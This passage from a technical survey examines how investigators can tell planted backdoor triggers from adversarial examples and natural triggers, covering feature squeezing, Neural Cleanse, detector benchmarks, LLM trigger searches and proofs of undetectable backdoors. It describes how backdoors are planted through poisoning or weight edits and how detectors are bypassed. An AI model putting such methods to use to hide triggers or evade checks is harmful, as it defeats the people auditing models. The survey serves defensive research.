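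| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change, out of 255 | Caught at four bits | Caught by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, small total change | 77% | 9 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, small change per pixel | 99% | 3 | 81.1 | 98.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 2% | 166 | 19.2 | 98.1 |
| Saliency map, few pixels | 8% | 228 | 4.1 | 83.7 |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | almost all | 4 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
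| Basic iterative, several steps | 99% | 2 | 15.0 | 55.0 |

Four-bit rounding misses most examples from the two attacks that change few pixels, for the same reason it misses the corner patch. Smoothing catches most of these examples because it removes isolated extreme pixels. It would have much less effect on a solid patch. Under Xu and colleagues' smoothing rule, a four-by-four-pixel white square on a black background would keep 15 of its 16 pixels.

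The last two rows are harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing missed these examples because the older attacks make larger perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner ones. That explanation fits the one-step attack better than the iterative one, which made smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack in the second row, both per pixel and in total. The strength of a perturbation alone does not predict whether it survives squeezing, and its pattern seems to matter too.

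Xu and colleagues recommend using several kinds of squeezing and taking the highest score. In 2017 their best combinations caught 98.15 per cent of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 84.53 per cent on CIFAR-10, and wrongly flagged 3.98 and 4.93 per cent of legitimate images. These attackers did not know about the detector. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found an adversarial example that survived one-bit rounding for every MNIST image they tried, though the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 3.86. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the combined detector on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with what they describe as minimal visual distortion.

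In reply, Xu and colleagues tested the first of these attacks on their own MNIST model with a much lower threshold. The attack succeeded 68 per cent of the time when any wrong label counted as success, but only 1 per cent when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Squeezing can therefore make attacks harder, but an input that keeps its label after squeezing may still be an adversarial example.

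Compression may even resemble the trigger. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) describes backdoors triggered by reduced colour depth and dithering, which scatters the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. It reports high attack success rates on four data sets. When testing such a model, reducing the colour depth of a clean photograph may add part of the trigger.

### Limits on the perturbation

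The second kind of squashing uses a function such as tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used it to make sure that their search for adversarial examples always produced a valid image. They write the change to pixel *i* as

*δ*ᵢ = ½( tanh(*w*ᵢ) + 1 ) − *x*ᵢ

and search over *w*, which can take any value. The altered pixel *x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ then always lies between 0 and 1. Simply cutting off values outside that range can leave the search stuck, because past the limit a small adjustment to a pixel no longer has any effect. The tanh function flattens out gradually instead.

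This formula still lets a black pixel become almost white, so a separate term, ‖*δ*‖, keeps the perturbation small. The search minimises ‖*δ*‖ + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*), where *f* is zero or less once the model gives the target label, and *c* sets the balance between keeping the change small and getting that label.

A related formula does impose a strict limit. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, describes a version that confines each pixel to a range around its original value. Apart from a constant that prevents numerical overflow, the altered pixel is

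*x*′ = *a* + ½( *b* − *a* )( tanh(*z*) + 1 )

where *a* is the larger of *x* − *ε* and the lowest valid value, and *b* is the smaller of *x* + *ε* and the highest. With *ε* at 8/255, a pixel of 119 can move only between 111 and 127, whatever the value of *z*.

An investigator could apply the same limit to a suspected trigger and check whether it still works. The corner patch would fade to a slight tint on nine pixels, and a model that had learned the black-and-white version might well not respond to it. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker would fade in the same way, although it needs no backdoor. A trigger that changes every pixel by less than 8 would be unaffected, as would an equally faint adversarial perturbation. Rounding tends to remove faint alterations and keep bold ones, while a strict limit does the reverse, and neither operation depends on whether a backdoor caused the model's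 response.

### Four detectors tried on both attacks

In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020, revised 2022) tested detectors designed for adversarial examples on triggered inputs. Feature squeezing failed because the model's confidence barely changed after squeezing and the triggers still worked after median smoothing, though the researchers give no detection rates. A method that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input also failed, because most of the copies still received the target label.

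Four other detectors worked. They rely on different signals:

- *Model mutation* adds random noise to the model's parameters to make 100 altered copies, then counts how many give the input a different label. Light noise changes the labels of many adversarial examples, while normal images mostly keep theirs. Under heavier noise most normal images change label too, but triggered ones tend to keep the target label, so for triggered inputs the detector treats stability as the warning sign.
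- *Activation space* trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and follows the predicted label through the network. A normal image usually keeps the same label from layer to layer. Adversarial and triggered images look like their original class in the early layers and switch to the wrong one later.
- *Kernel density estimation* measures how close an image's last-layer activations are to those of ordinary images with the same predicted label.
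- *Local intrinsic dimensionality* examines the distances to an image's nearest ordinary neighbours in several of the last layers.

The density score for an image *x* with predicted label *t* is

KDE(*x*, *t*) = (1/|*X*ₜ|) Σ exp( −‖*φ*(*x*ᵢ) − *φ*(*x*)‖² / *σ*² )

where *X*ₜ is a set of ordinary images with that label, *φ* gives the activations, and *σ* sets how quickly the influence of distant images fades. A low score means that few ordinary images are nearby.

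For the last detector, let *r*₁ to *r*ₖ be the distances to the *k* nearest ordinary images, in increasing order. The score is

LID(*x*, *t*) = −( (1/*k*) Σ log( *r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ ) )⁻¹

An input whose nearest ordinary images are at distances of 1, 2 and 4 scores 1.44, while one whose nearest ordinary images are at 3, 3.5 and 4 scores 7.12. A high score means that these images are all about equally far from the input, as they would be if it lay outside their group.

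Jin and colleagues tested the detectors on models with planted backdoors. They used white squares as triggers on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and two more complex patterns on celebrity photographs. One of those patterns was spread over the whole photograph. They made the adversarial examples with a Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

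| Detector | Input | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, square trigger | Faces, spread trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | adversarial | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.849 |
| | triggered | 0.927 | 0.818 | 0.965 | 0.808 |
| Activation space | adversarial | 0.999 | 0.850 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| | triggered | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| Kernel density | adversarial | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.780 |
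| | triggered | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.709 |
| Local dimensionality | adversarial | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| | triggered | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.877 | 0.759 |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy is higher for triggered inputs than for adversarial examples. It was higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but lower in five and tied in one.

Kernel density estimation shows most clearly how triggered inputs and adversarial examples are related. Jin and colleagues used the same score and threshold for both, and both usually lay farther from ordinary images of the predicted class than normal images did. On the three models with compact triggers, the two differed in degree. Triggered inputs lay farther out than adversarial examples and overlapped less with normal images, which made them easier to detect.

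Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack has to do. An adversarial perturbation is made for one photograph and can move it just past the boundary between "dog" and "bird". A fixed trigger has to work on every photograph, so it usually moves them well past the boundary. The mutation results fit this explanation. Adversarial examples were the least stable, triggered inputs were the most stable, and normal images fell in between.

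The adversarial examples came from an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change, while most of the triggers were bold squares, so the difference in scores may reflect the size of the alteration more than the presence of a backdoor. Results from the model with the spread trigger support this concern, because its triggered inputs scored lower than adversarial examples on three of the four detectors. A universal adversarial patch of the same size and shape as the trigger would have made a fairer comparison.

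The shared anomaly also has a simple explanation. In both cases the model has labeled a picture of one thing as another, so we would expect the picture to look odd among ordinary examples of that label. An unaltered picture of a dog that the model misclassified as a bird might look odd too. The experiment shows that both kinds of input are unusual, but showing that they have anything more specific in common would require ordinary mistakes as a control.

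*DetectViT* (2026) applies the idea to vision transformers, image models that use parallel "attention heads" to relate the parts of a picture to one another. It measures how consistent the heads are with each other and how much their entropy, or spread of attention, varies. The peak signals were substantially higher for triggered inputs than for clean ones. Head consistency suits patch triggers and entropy variation suits blended ones, so here too the useful evidence depends on the form of the trigger.

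### Counting the steps to another answer

Instead of squeezing an image, an investigator can push it towards a different answer and measure how hard it resists. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with an ordinary adversarial attack that proceeds in small steps:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₖ + *α* · sign( ∇ℓ( *f*(*x*ₖ), *y* ) ) )

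Each step moves every pixel by *α*, here 1/255, in the direction that most increases the model's error on the image's label *y*. The operator Π pulls the image back if the total change exceeds the limit. The researchers recorded the number of steps *k* needed to change the label.

The researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers by poisoning 10 per cent of the training data. For all six, triggered images generally needed more steps to change label than clean ones. The paper shows the counts only as histograms, without averages, and the distributions overlap. Some triggered images changed label after a few steps, and a threshold that suited one backdoor would not suit another.

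With every backdoor, at least 40 per cent of the triggered images received their true label once they had lost the target label. For example, a picture of a dog that the trigger had caused the model to label "bird" was often relabelled "dog". Yin and colleagues suggest that the perturbation removed the influence of the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the model classified the image by the rest of its content.

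They used both observations to build a defence for poisoned training sets. It ranks the images by step count, giving extra weight to those on which the model's error is least sensitive to small changes, and treats the top 20 per cent as suspect. It then relabels the suspects with the labels they received after the attack, retrains the model, and lowers the suspect share in stages until accuracy stops improving. Over five kinds of backdoor, the ranking caught 98.35 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000 images with 5,000 poisoned, it would catch about 4,900 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 600 clean ones. The defence cut the average attack success rate over the six backdoors from 99.73 to 0.33 per cent, but it worked less well when only 1 per cent of the data was poisoned.

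Yin and colleagues also tested SCALE-UP, a detector that multiplies pixel values instead of compressing them and flags images whose label stays the same. In their tests, it flagged 31.73 per cent of the poisoned images and 31.75 per cent of the clean ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

The study counted steps for triggered and clean images, but not for adversarial examples. An adversarial example just past the boundary should need very few steps to change the model's answer, in line with the results of Jin and colleagues, and an altered image of a dog might also be labeled "dog" again. A strong adversarial patch that works on thousands of photographs could need many more steps. A high count therefore suggests that the answer is hard to change, which can result from a backdoor but might also result from a strong patch.

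### Using the checks together

No published study seems to have combined clustering, heatmaps and squashing to decide whether triggered inputs are adversarial examples. A few have combined two of the three, always to find or remove backdoors. Schulth and colleagues cluster the heatmaps themselves, which merges two checks into one, so their result cannot count as separate support from each. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a method by Xiang and colleagues that pairs clustering with blurring. After blurring, most images in the poisoned cluster return to their true class, but the triggers were single pixels, which blurring removes easily.

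*FaceHack* (2020) tried both activation clustering and adding noise on the same backdoored face-recognition models, whose triggers were facial expressions and photo filters. Clustering identified 60 per cent of the triggered images for an open mouth and 68 per cent for a smile filter, but did poorly on the other triggers. The noise defence relies on a face's genuine features withstanding noise better than the trigger does. Jin and colleagues found the opposite for their triggers, but these were mostly solid squares, so both could be right about different triggers.

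The three checks are not independent. Activations and heatmaps come from the same model processing the same image, and relevance propagation computes the heatmap from the activations. Squeezing adds a second input, but the same model processes it. The shape of the alteration also affects more than one check. A bold patch in the corner, whether it is a trigger or an adversarial patch, tends to produce a bright spot on the heatmap and to survive rounding.

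Combining the three checks helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each check wrongly pointed to a backdoor for 5 per cent of adversarial patches, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together for one patch in 8,000. If they were always wrong about the same patches, all three would be wrong for one in 20. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to run all three checks on the same triggered inputs and on adversarial patches of the same size and shape, and record how often the errors coincide.

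## Searching trained models for triggers nobody planted

All the checks described so far start from a suspicious input. Someone who has just downloaded a classifier usually has no such input, only the model and some ordinary photographs. They can still search for a pattern that makes the model label any photograph "bird". Such a search can expose a planted backdoor, but it can also find patterns that work on a model nobody has tampered with.

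### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a search that later studies often use for comparison. They reasoned that a backdoor gives a model a shortcut to one label. Making an ordinary classifier label every dog, frog and truck a "bird" should take a large alteration, but nine pixels are enough if the classifier has learned the corner patch. A label is therefore suspicious if an unusually small alteration can make the model assign it to every image.

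The search describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask *m*, which gives the degree to which the pattern covers each pixel:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between blend the two. For each label *y*ₜ in turn, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

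ℓ( *y*ₜ, *f*(*x*′) ) + *λ* · |*m*|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the model's error if *y*ₜ were the right answer, so it is small when the pattern produces that label. The second term adds up the mask's values and so penalises large patterns. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight *λ* during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99 per cent of the images.

The search yields one pattern per label. To decide whether any of them is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse compares each mask's size *s*ₜ with the median size:

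anomaly index = | *s*ₜ − median | / ( 1.4826 × MAD )

The MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. The method flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

Suppose the search returns a mask of size 12 for "bird" and masks of size 50, 55, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 75 and 80 for the other nine classes. The median is 63.5 and the MAD is 7.5. The index for "bird" is 51.5 divided by 11.1, or about 4.6, so the method flags it. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.2.

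In 2019, Wang and colleagues tried this on six models with backdoors. They had made four of them by poisoning the training data, using a white square as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack that uses triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2.

The method also flagged untargeted labels, 23 in a poisoned face classifier with 1,283 labels and one in another face model. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,282 untargeted labels would fall below the threshold by chance, so 23 is not surprising. But the clean version of the same classifier had none, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that these labels are easier to attack and that users benefit from the warning. That is a good reason to repair the model, but it also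 means that a small mask indicates a weakness without showing whether someone planted it.

The search can also miss backdoors. It looks for a single mask and pattern that work on every image, so it cannot reconstruct a trigger that changes with the image. In the 2022 tests in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing*, Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 0.83 per cent, but had no effect on a trigger that warps the image, which still worked 99.50 per cent of the time. Neural Cleanse also failed against an ordinary patch that made the model label each class as the next one, probably because no single label stood out.

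### The same search on a clean model

The formula that Neural Cleanse minimises has no term for how the model came to respond to the pattern. Brown and colleagues made their toaster sticker with a very similar search, but Neural Cleanse also shrinks the patch. Both searches produce universal adversarial patches. Neural Cleanse can always find a pattern for "bird" on a clean model, even if that pattern has to be a picture of a bird covering the whole photograph.

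Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks by saying that an adversarial alteration works only on the image it was made for. That leaves out universal perturbations and patches, which work across many images and were both known by 2019. Finding a pattern that works across many images is therefore not evidence of tampering by itself. The evidence comes from comparing the sizes of the patterns needed to reach each label. This comparison assumes that a clean model's labels are about equally hard to reach and that a planted trigger is smaller than any pattern a clean model would respond to.

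### Triggers that look unlike the planted one

When Neural Cleanse finds a backdoor, the trigger it recovers may differ from the one the attacker planted. The table gives the sizes of the planted and recovered triggers in the 2019 experiments, measured as the sum of the mask's values.

| Model | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, square | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs, square | 16 | 14.71 |
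| Faces, 1,283 people, square | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces, 65 people, square | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the planted one and looked roughly similar. In the last two, it was elsewhere, looked different, and was between six and eleven times smaller. All the recovered triggers still worked at least 97.5 per cent of the time.

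Wang and colleagues also found that planted and recovered triggers excited the same neurons. In the digit classifier, the neurons most relevant to the backdoor averaged an activation of 1.19 on ordinary images, 4.20 with the recovered trigger and 4.74 with the planted one. In the model with the watermark, the figures were 1.20, 6.93 and 13.97. This is evidence that both triggers use the same backdoor, although any pattern that produces the target label would probably excite some of the neurons the label depends on.

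In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) focused on such alternative triggers, investigating whether someone without the attacker's trigger could control a poisoned classifier. They computed adversarial examples on a version of the classifier that averages its answers over noisy copies of the image, because people can interpret the resulting examples more easily. For poisoned classifiers, these examples contained conspicuous patches of colour, often matching the planted trigger's colours. A person picked out a patch, and the researchers tested it as a trigger on other images.

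The next table shows attack success rates in per cent for three ways of poisoning ImageNet classifiers. The last column is a control in which the researchers cropped patches at random from the same adversarial examples.

| Poisoning method | Classes | Planted trigger | Alternative trigger | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60 | 98.80 | 20.39 |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60 | 89.20 | 11.02 |
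| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00 | 99.80 | 14.93 |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55 | 82.30 | 14.32 |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.00 | 93.80 | 8.23 |
| Clean-label | 5 | 58.95 | 67.90 | 18.02 |

The alternative trigger outperformed the planted one in every row. The margin may be somewhat inflated, because the 89.20 per cent in the second row is for the best of several patches, and the researchers used only 50 test images for the two-class models and 200 for the five-class ones. Still, the alternatives clearly worked, including in a harder case where the planted trigger was black and white and the model had to recognise pandas. Two noisy patches that looked nothing like the planted trigger succeeded 88.60 and 83.00 per cent of the time, compared with 75.80 per cent for the planted trigger itself.

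Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers to address the possible objection that these patches were ordinary adversarial patches, which would work on any classifier. The resulting adversarial examples showed much less distinct patches of colour, and the triggers made from them caused few errors.

They also ran a study with 15 people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors. Each person judged 50 classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned models. Those who used the full method were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw adversarial examples of the unaveraged classifier and 52 per cent for those who saw heatmaps. The triggers that the full-method group built worked 97 per cent of the time on poisoned models and 6 per cent on clean ones.

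The 2020 results are good evidence that poisoning made these classifiers unusually easy to attack, but weaker evidence that clean classifiers lack triggers. A person picking coloured patches by eye found none that worked on the clean models, though a more thorough search might have.

### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

Tao and colleagues carried out such a search in 2022. In an ordinary VGG16 network trained on ImageNet and downloaded from the official PyTorch website, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1 per cent of the image, that produced its target label on 93.82 per cent of 50,000 validation images. Sun and colleagues used larger patches, of 30 by 30 pixels. A planted trigger that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6 per cent of the image, so the natural trigger on this model was smaller, which contradicts the second assumption behind Neural Cleanse.

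They define a backdoor by its effect. A model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and some fixed transformation makes it assign the target label to most inputs without changing what people see in them. Because nobody has a formula for what people see, they instead limit the size of the change, which they may measure in pixels or in more abstract features, such as the picture's style. They counted a natural trigger as valid only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted trigger in the literature.

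They applied the definition to 56 downloaded models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse computer code. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24 in the same models, and two later scanners found 53 and 65.

The gap between 65 and 315 needs careful reading because the three older scanners look for patches and found only patches, while Tao and colleagues also searched for blends, filters and other forms. Someone checking whether an attacker has tampered with a model would not want a scanner to report natural backdoors at all, since each report could lead to a false accusation. The counts measure how many working triggers each search could find, not how often the anomaly index would have marked a clean model as tampered.

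Natural counterparts were more common for some triggers than for others. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 models in 2022, using each model's highest rate among the target labels tried.

| Form of trigger | Natural success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95 |
| Faint hidden code | 95.53 |
| Change of style, such as sunrise colours | 89.78 |
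| Fixed patch | 88.31 |
| Blend with another picture | 86.39 |
| Patch whose place and pattern vary with the image | 83.58 |
| Imitation of a reflection | 79.72 |
| Faint stripes | 68.65 |
| Photo filter | 67.99 |
| Pixels whose position and colour vary with the image | 57.73 |
| Warping of the image | 31.50 |

The first row is the least convincing, because "aeroplane" is hardly a mistake when half the picture shows one. Tao and colleagues also find the result unsurprising. The last row is more useful to an investigator. The researchers conclude that natural warping backdoors do not occur, because such fine distortions do not appear in real photographs. If so, a warp that almost always produces the target label would suggest tampering, though one of the 20 clean models gave that label to 46.38 per cent of warped images.

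Tao and colleagues trace most natural backdoors to the training data. They constructed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five other models with different architectures. Most succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. A style trigger did worse on three of the models but still changed about half the labels. When they retrained one network with smaller batches of images, success rates fell by about 20 percentage points, but the triggers still worked at least about half the time. They suspect the models learn the same superficial cues from the same photographs.

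This transfer helps with the question of origin, because a natural trigger should usually also work on the comparison model in the clean-model test.

Tests that need only one model do less well. Tao and colleagues tried activation clustering, which could not pick out the natural triggers, and STRIP. STRIP lays other photographs over a suspicious image and flags it if the label hardly changes, on the assumption that a trigger will determine the label whatever surrounds it. With natural patches, it caught more than 80 per cent of triggered images on only three of 20 ImageNet models. They attribute both failures to natural triggers mixing with the ordinary features of other photographs.

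Adversarial training offered some protection. Among five ImageNet models trained to resist small perturbations, the search still found patches with success rates above 70 per cent for the less resistant ones. For the most resistant model, a patch had to exceed the size limit to work, but that model classified only 56.13 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 75.80 per cent for the normal one.

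### Adversarial examples made on backdoored models

Natural backdoors show that a clean model can respond to something very like a trigger. Planting a backdoor also makes ordinary adversarial examples tend to receive the target label. On CIFAR-10, more than 40 per cent of them did so in both the 2024 study by Niu and colleagues and the 2022 paper it extended. The effect appeared with several kinds of trigger and data set, and in the 2024 study also with several methods of making adversarial examples.

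Both papers report distances between images in the features of the last convolutional layer, averaged over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In 2022, the researchers measured the distance from triggered images to adversarial examples made on a clean model and to those made on the tampered model. In 2024, they measured the distance from the tampered model's adversarial examples to the clean model's adversarial examples and to the triggered images.

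| Trigger | 2022: triggered to clean model's examples | 2022: triggered to tampered model's examples | 2024: tampered model's to clean model's examples | 2024: tampered model's examples to triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 135.91 | 78.18 | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| Blend | 124.22 | 75.09 | 1.60 | 0.82 |
| Varies with the image | 40.42 | 28.66 | 1.64 | 0.75 |
| Warp | 48.13 | 15.85 | 2.64 | 0.90 |

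For a BadNets patch in 2024, the two distances were 2.09 and 0.97. The 2022 and 2024 numbers are on different scales and measure different pairs, so we can compare them only within each year. In both years, the tampered model's adversarial examples were closest to the triggered images. The difference was largest for the warp, where the distance was about a third of the alternative, and smallest for the 2022 trigger that varies with the image, where it was about 70 per cent.

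These distances do not show that an adversarial example contains anything like the trigger. Many of the adversarial examples receive the same target label as the triggered images, and any two images that a model labels "bird" are likely to have similar features in its last layers. A better comparison would include unaltered photographs of birds. If the adversarial examples were much closer to the triggered images than to these photographs, they would share something specific to the backdoor.

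The researchers also prove a result for a much simpler model, a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern *P* added to the image. Let *r* be an adversarial perturbation and *r*ₚ the part of it that points in the direction of *P*. If *ℓ* training images carry the trigger, there are *K* classes, and the model separates the clean training images by a margin *τ*, then under some further assumptions

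|*r*ₚ| / |*r*| ≥ *a* / √( *a*² + *b*² )

where *a* = (√2 − 1) *ℓ*|*P*|² and *b* = *ℓ*|*P*|² + √2*K* / (exp(*τ*) + *K*).

They take this to mean that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the formula doesn't support so strong a claim. Since *b* is always larger than *ℓ*|*P*|², the right-hand side cannot exceed about 0.38, which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. A random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, would typically score about 0.02. When the bound is near its maximum, the theorem therefore guarantees much more overlap than chance would produce, but it still allows most of the perturbation to point elsewhere.

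An investigator can compute adversarial examples on a suspect model and check whether one label is far more common than the rest, but a model without this bias may still have a backdoor. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors by editing a trained network's weights directly, without poisoned data, and the adversarial examples of these models did not favour the target label. The bias is therefore a side effect of only some ways of planting a backdoor. It could also come from a class that is naturally easy to reach.

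### How a small trigger limits robustness

Hand-edited backdoors show that the bias is avoidable, but a small trigger always leaves some weakness behind. Abad and colleagues argued in 2026 that it cannot coexist with robustness around both the ordinary image and the triggered one. The reasoning needs only geometry. Let *d* be the distance between a photograph of a dog and the same photograph with the trigger. Suppose the model answers "dog" for every image less than *r*₁ from the first and "bird" for every image less than *r*₂ from the second. These two regions cannot overlap, because the model gives each image only one label, so

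*r*₁ + *r*₂ ≤ *d*

We can check this with the corner patch by counting changed pixels. If all nine pixels of the patch differ from the photograph, an image with only five of them stamped is five pixels away from the plain photograph and four away from the fully stamped one. The model gives that image only one label, so some change of at most five pixels must either make the model misclassify the plain dog, as a "bird" or something else, or make the trigger fail.

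This helps explain why Abad and colleagues still found working alternatives after defences had disabled the planted trigger. If the model's response is robust around the triggered image, many slightly different patterns will also work. The defences had probably removed the response to one pattern and left the wider weakness in place. If the model's response is robust around the plain image up to a distance greater than *d*, the trigger cannot work at all. This happened in Manoj and Blum's experiments, where adversarial training stopped the faint X from working.

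The inequality holds for any classifier and any alteration that changes its answer. That includes an adversarial patch on a clean model, so the inequality can't show where the weakness came from. It also barely constrains the two radii when the trigger is large. If *d* is the greatest change in any one pixel, a black-and-white patch can make *d* as large as the scale allows.

### Unintended triggers in language models

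A trigger for a language model may be a word, a phrase or a style of writing. Searching for one is harder than searching for an image trigger because words are discrete, so a program can't change a word slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Scanners instead search over weighted mixtures of words and push the weights towards a single word at each position.

In 2022, Tao and colleagues used two such scanners on 14 ordinary classifiers, ten that judge whether a film review is positive or negative and four that sort news stories by topic. For every classifier, they found a natural trigger of at most ten words with a success rate above 80 per cent. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed one film-review model's answer on about 90 per cent of test reviews. The effect may come from the name of the review website Rotten Tomatoes, which would fit the finding that natural backdoors come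 mainly from the training data. For another model, a single word had a success rate of 84.78 per cent.

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted triggers that made a text-generating model produce particular harmful outputs, then gave contestants the outputs and asked them to find the triggers. They scored entries on recall, which measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones, and on success rate, which measured how often the submitted triggers produced the required output.

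*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that a high success rate was much easier to achieve than high recall. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what submitting random sentences that resemble the planted triggers would get. The contestants had found many inputs that forced the harmful output, but these were mostly unintended triggers. The organisers could tell them from the planted ones because they had a list of the planted triggers. Someone investigating a real model has no such list, and the 2023 results give little hope of reconstructing it from the outputs alone.

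### Evidence from the weights

An investigator who has the model's weights can also remove parts of the network and see which triggers stop working. Fine-pruning, for example, removes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate and then briefly retrains the model on clean data. The idea is that a planted backdoor may occupy these spare neurons, whereas a natural one relies on neurons the model needs for its normal work. Tao and colleagues found in 2022 that pruning hardly affected natural patches, which is consistent with the claim about natural backdoors.

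Planted backdoors often survived too. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing* (2022), five backdoors planted in models trained on CIFAR-10 still had success rates between 65.86 and 99.36 per cent after fine-pruning. Plain retraining on clean images worked better on CIFAR-10, cutting the success rate of a BadNets patch from 100 to 6.53 per cent, but on a data set with 200 classes the same kind of patch still worked 99.26 per cent of the time. A trigger that survives such treatment may therefore be natural or planted. One that disappears while the model stays accurate looks more like a planted trigger, but only if natural triggers of the same size survive the same treatment on the same model.

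A comparison with an earlier version of the model is more informative. Developers make many language models by fine-tuning a published base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. An investigator who has both versions can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see what the fine-tuning changed, and can also try a suspected trigger on both. Trying the trigger on both is a form of the clean-model test in which the two models are unusually well matched, because one was trained from the other.

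With access to the weights, an investigator can also restore some of the base model's weights and check whether the trigger stops working while the model otherwise behaves the same. If it does, that would tie the response to a particular change in the weights, which is better evidence of its origin than any success rate on the finished model. The test requires an authentic copy of the base model without the backdoor.

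Even then, an investigator can use the weights to tell when the model learned the response, but not whether anyone intended it. Fine-tuning on honest film reviews could teach a model to react to "tomatoes", and an attacker could teach it the same reaction with poisoned reviews. Both would change the weights, perhaps in much the same way. To tell them apart, the investigator would need the training texts or a reliable record of who supplied them.

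## What can be proved about telling them apart

More data or a better threshold might fix some failures of the tests described so far. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved that some failures are unavoidable, but each proof relies on assumptions about the model, the attacker and what the investigator can see.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

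They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the delivered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The table shows their three main results. Each depends on a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

| What the investigator can see | Models covered | Problem assumed to be hard |
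|---|---|---|
| Answers only | any classifier | reversing a "one-way function", which is easy to compute forwards |
| Weights and training data | one hidden layer of random cosine features | finding short vectors in a "lattice", a regular grid of points in many dimensions |
| Weights and training data | one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero | finding a fully connected group of points hidden in a random network |

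These assumptions limit every efficient test of the model, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Suppose Neural Cleanse flagged backdoored cosine networks noticeably more often than honestly trained ones. Anyone could then turn it into an efficient method for solving the lattice problem. If the lattice problem is hard, Neural Cleanse must therefore flag both kinds of network at practically the same rate. The same argument applies to statistics computed from the weights and to searches for adversarial examples that favour one label.

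The argument does not cover an investigator who already has a triggered input. In the cosine networks, the same small addition works on every input, so one triggered application and its original are enough to reveal the key. The investigator can then try the addition on other applications and on a model trained with random numbers from a trusted source.

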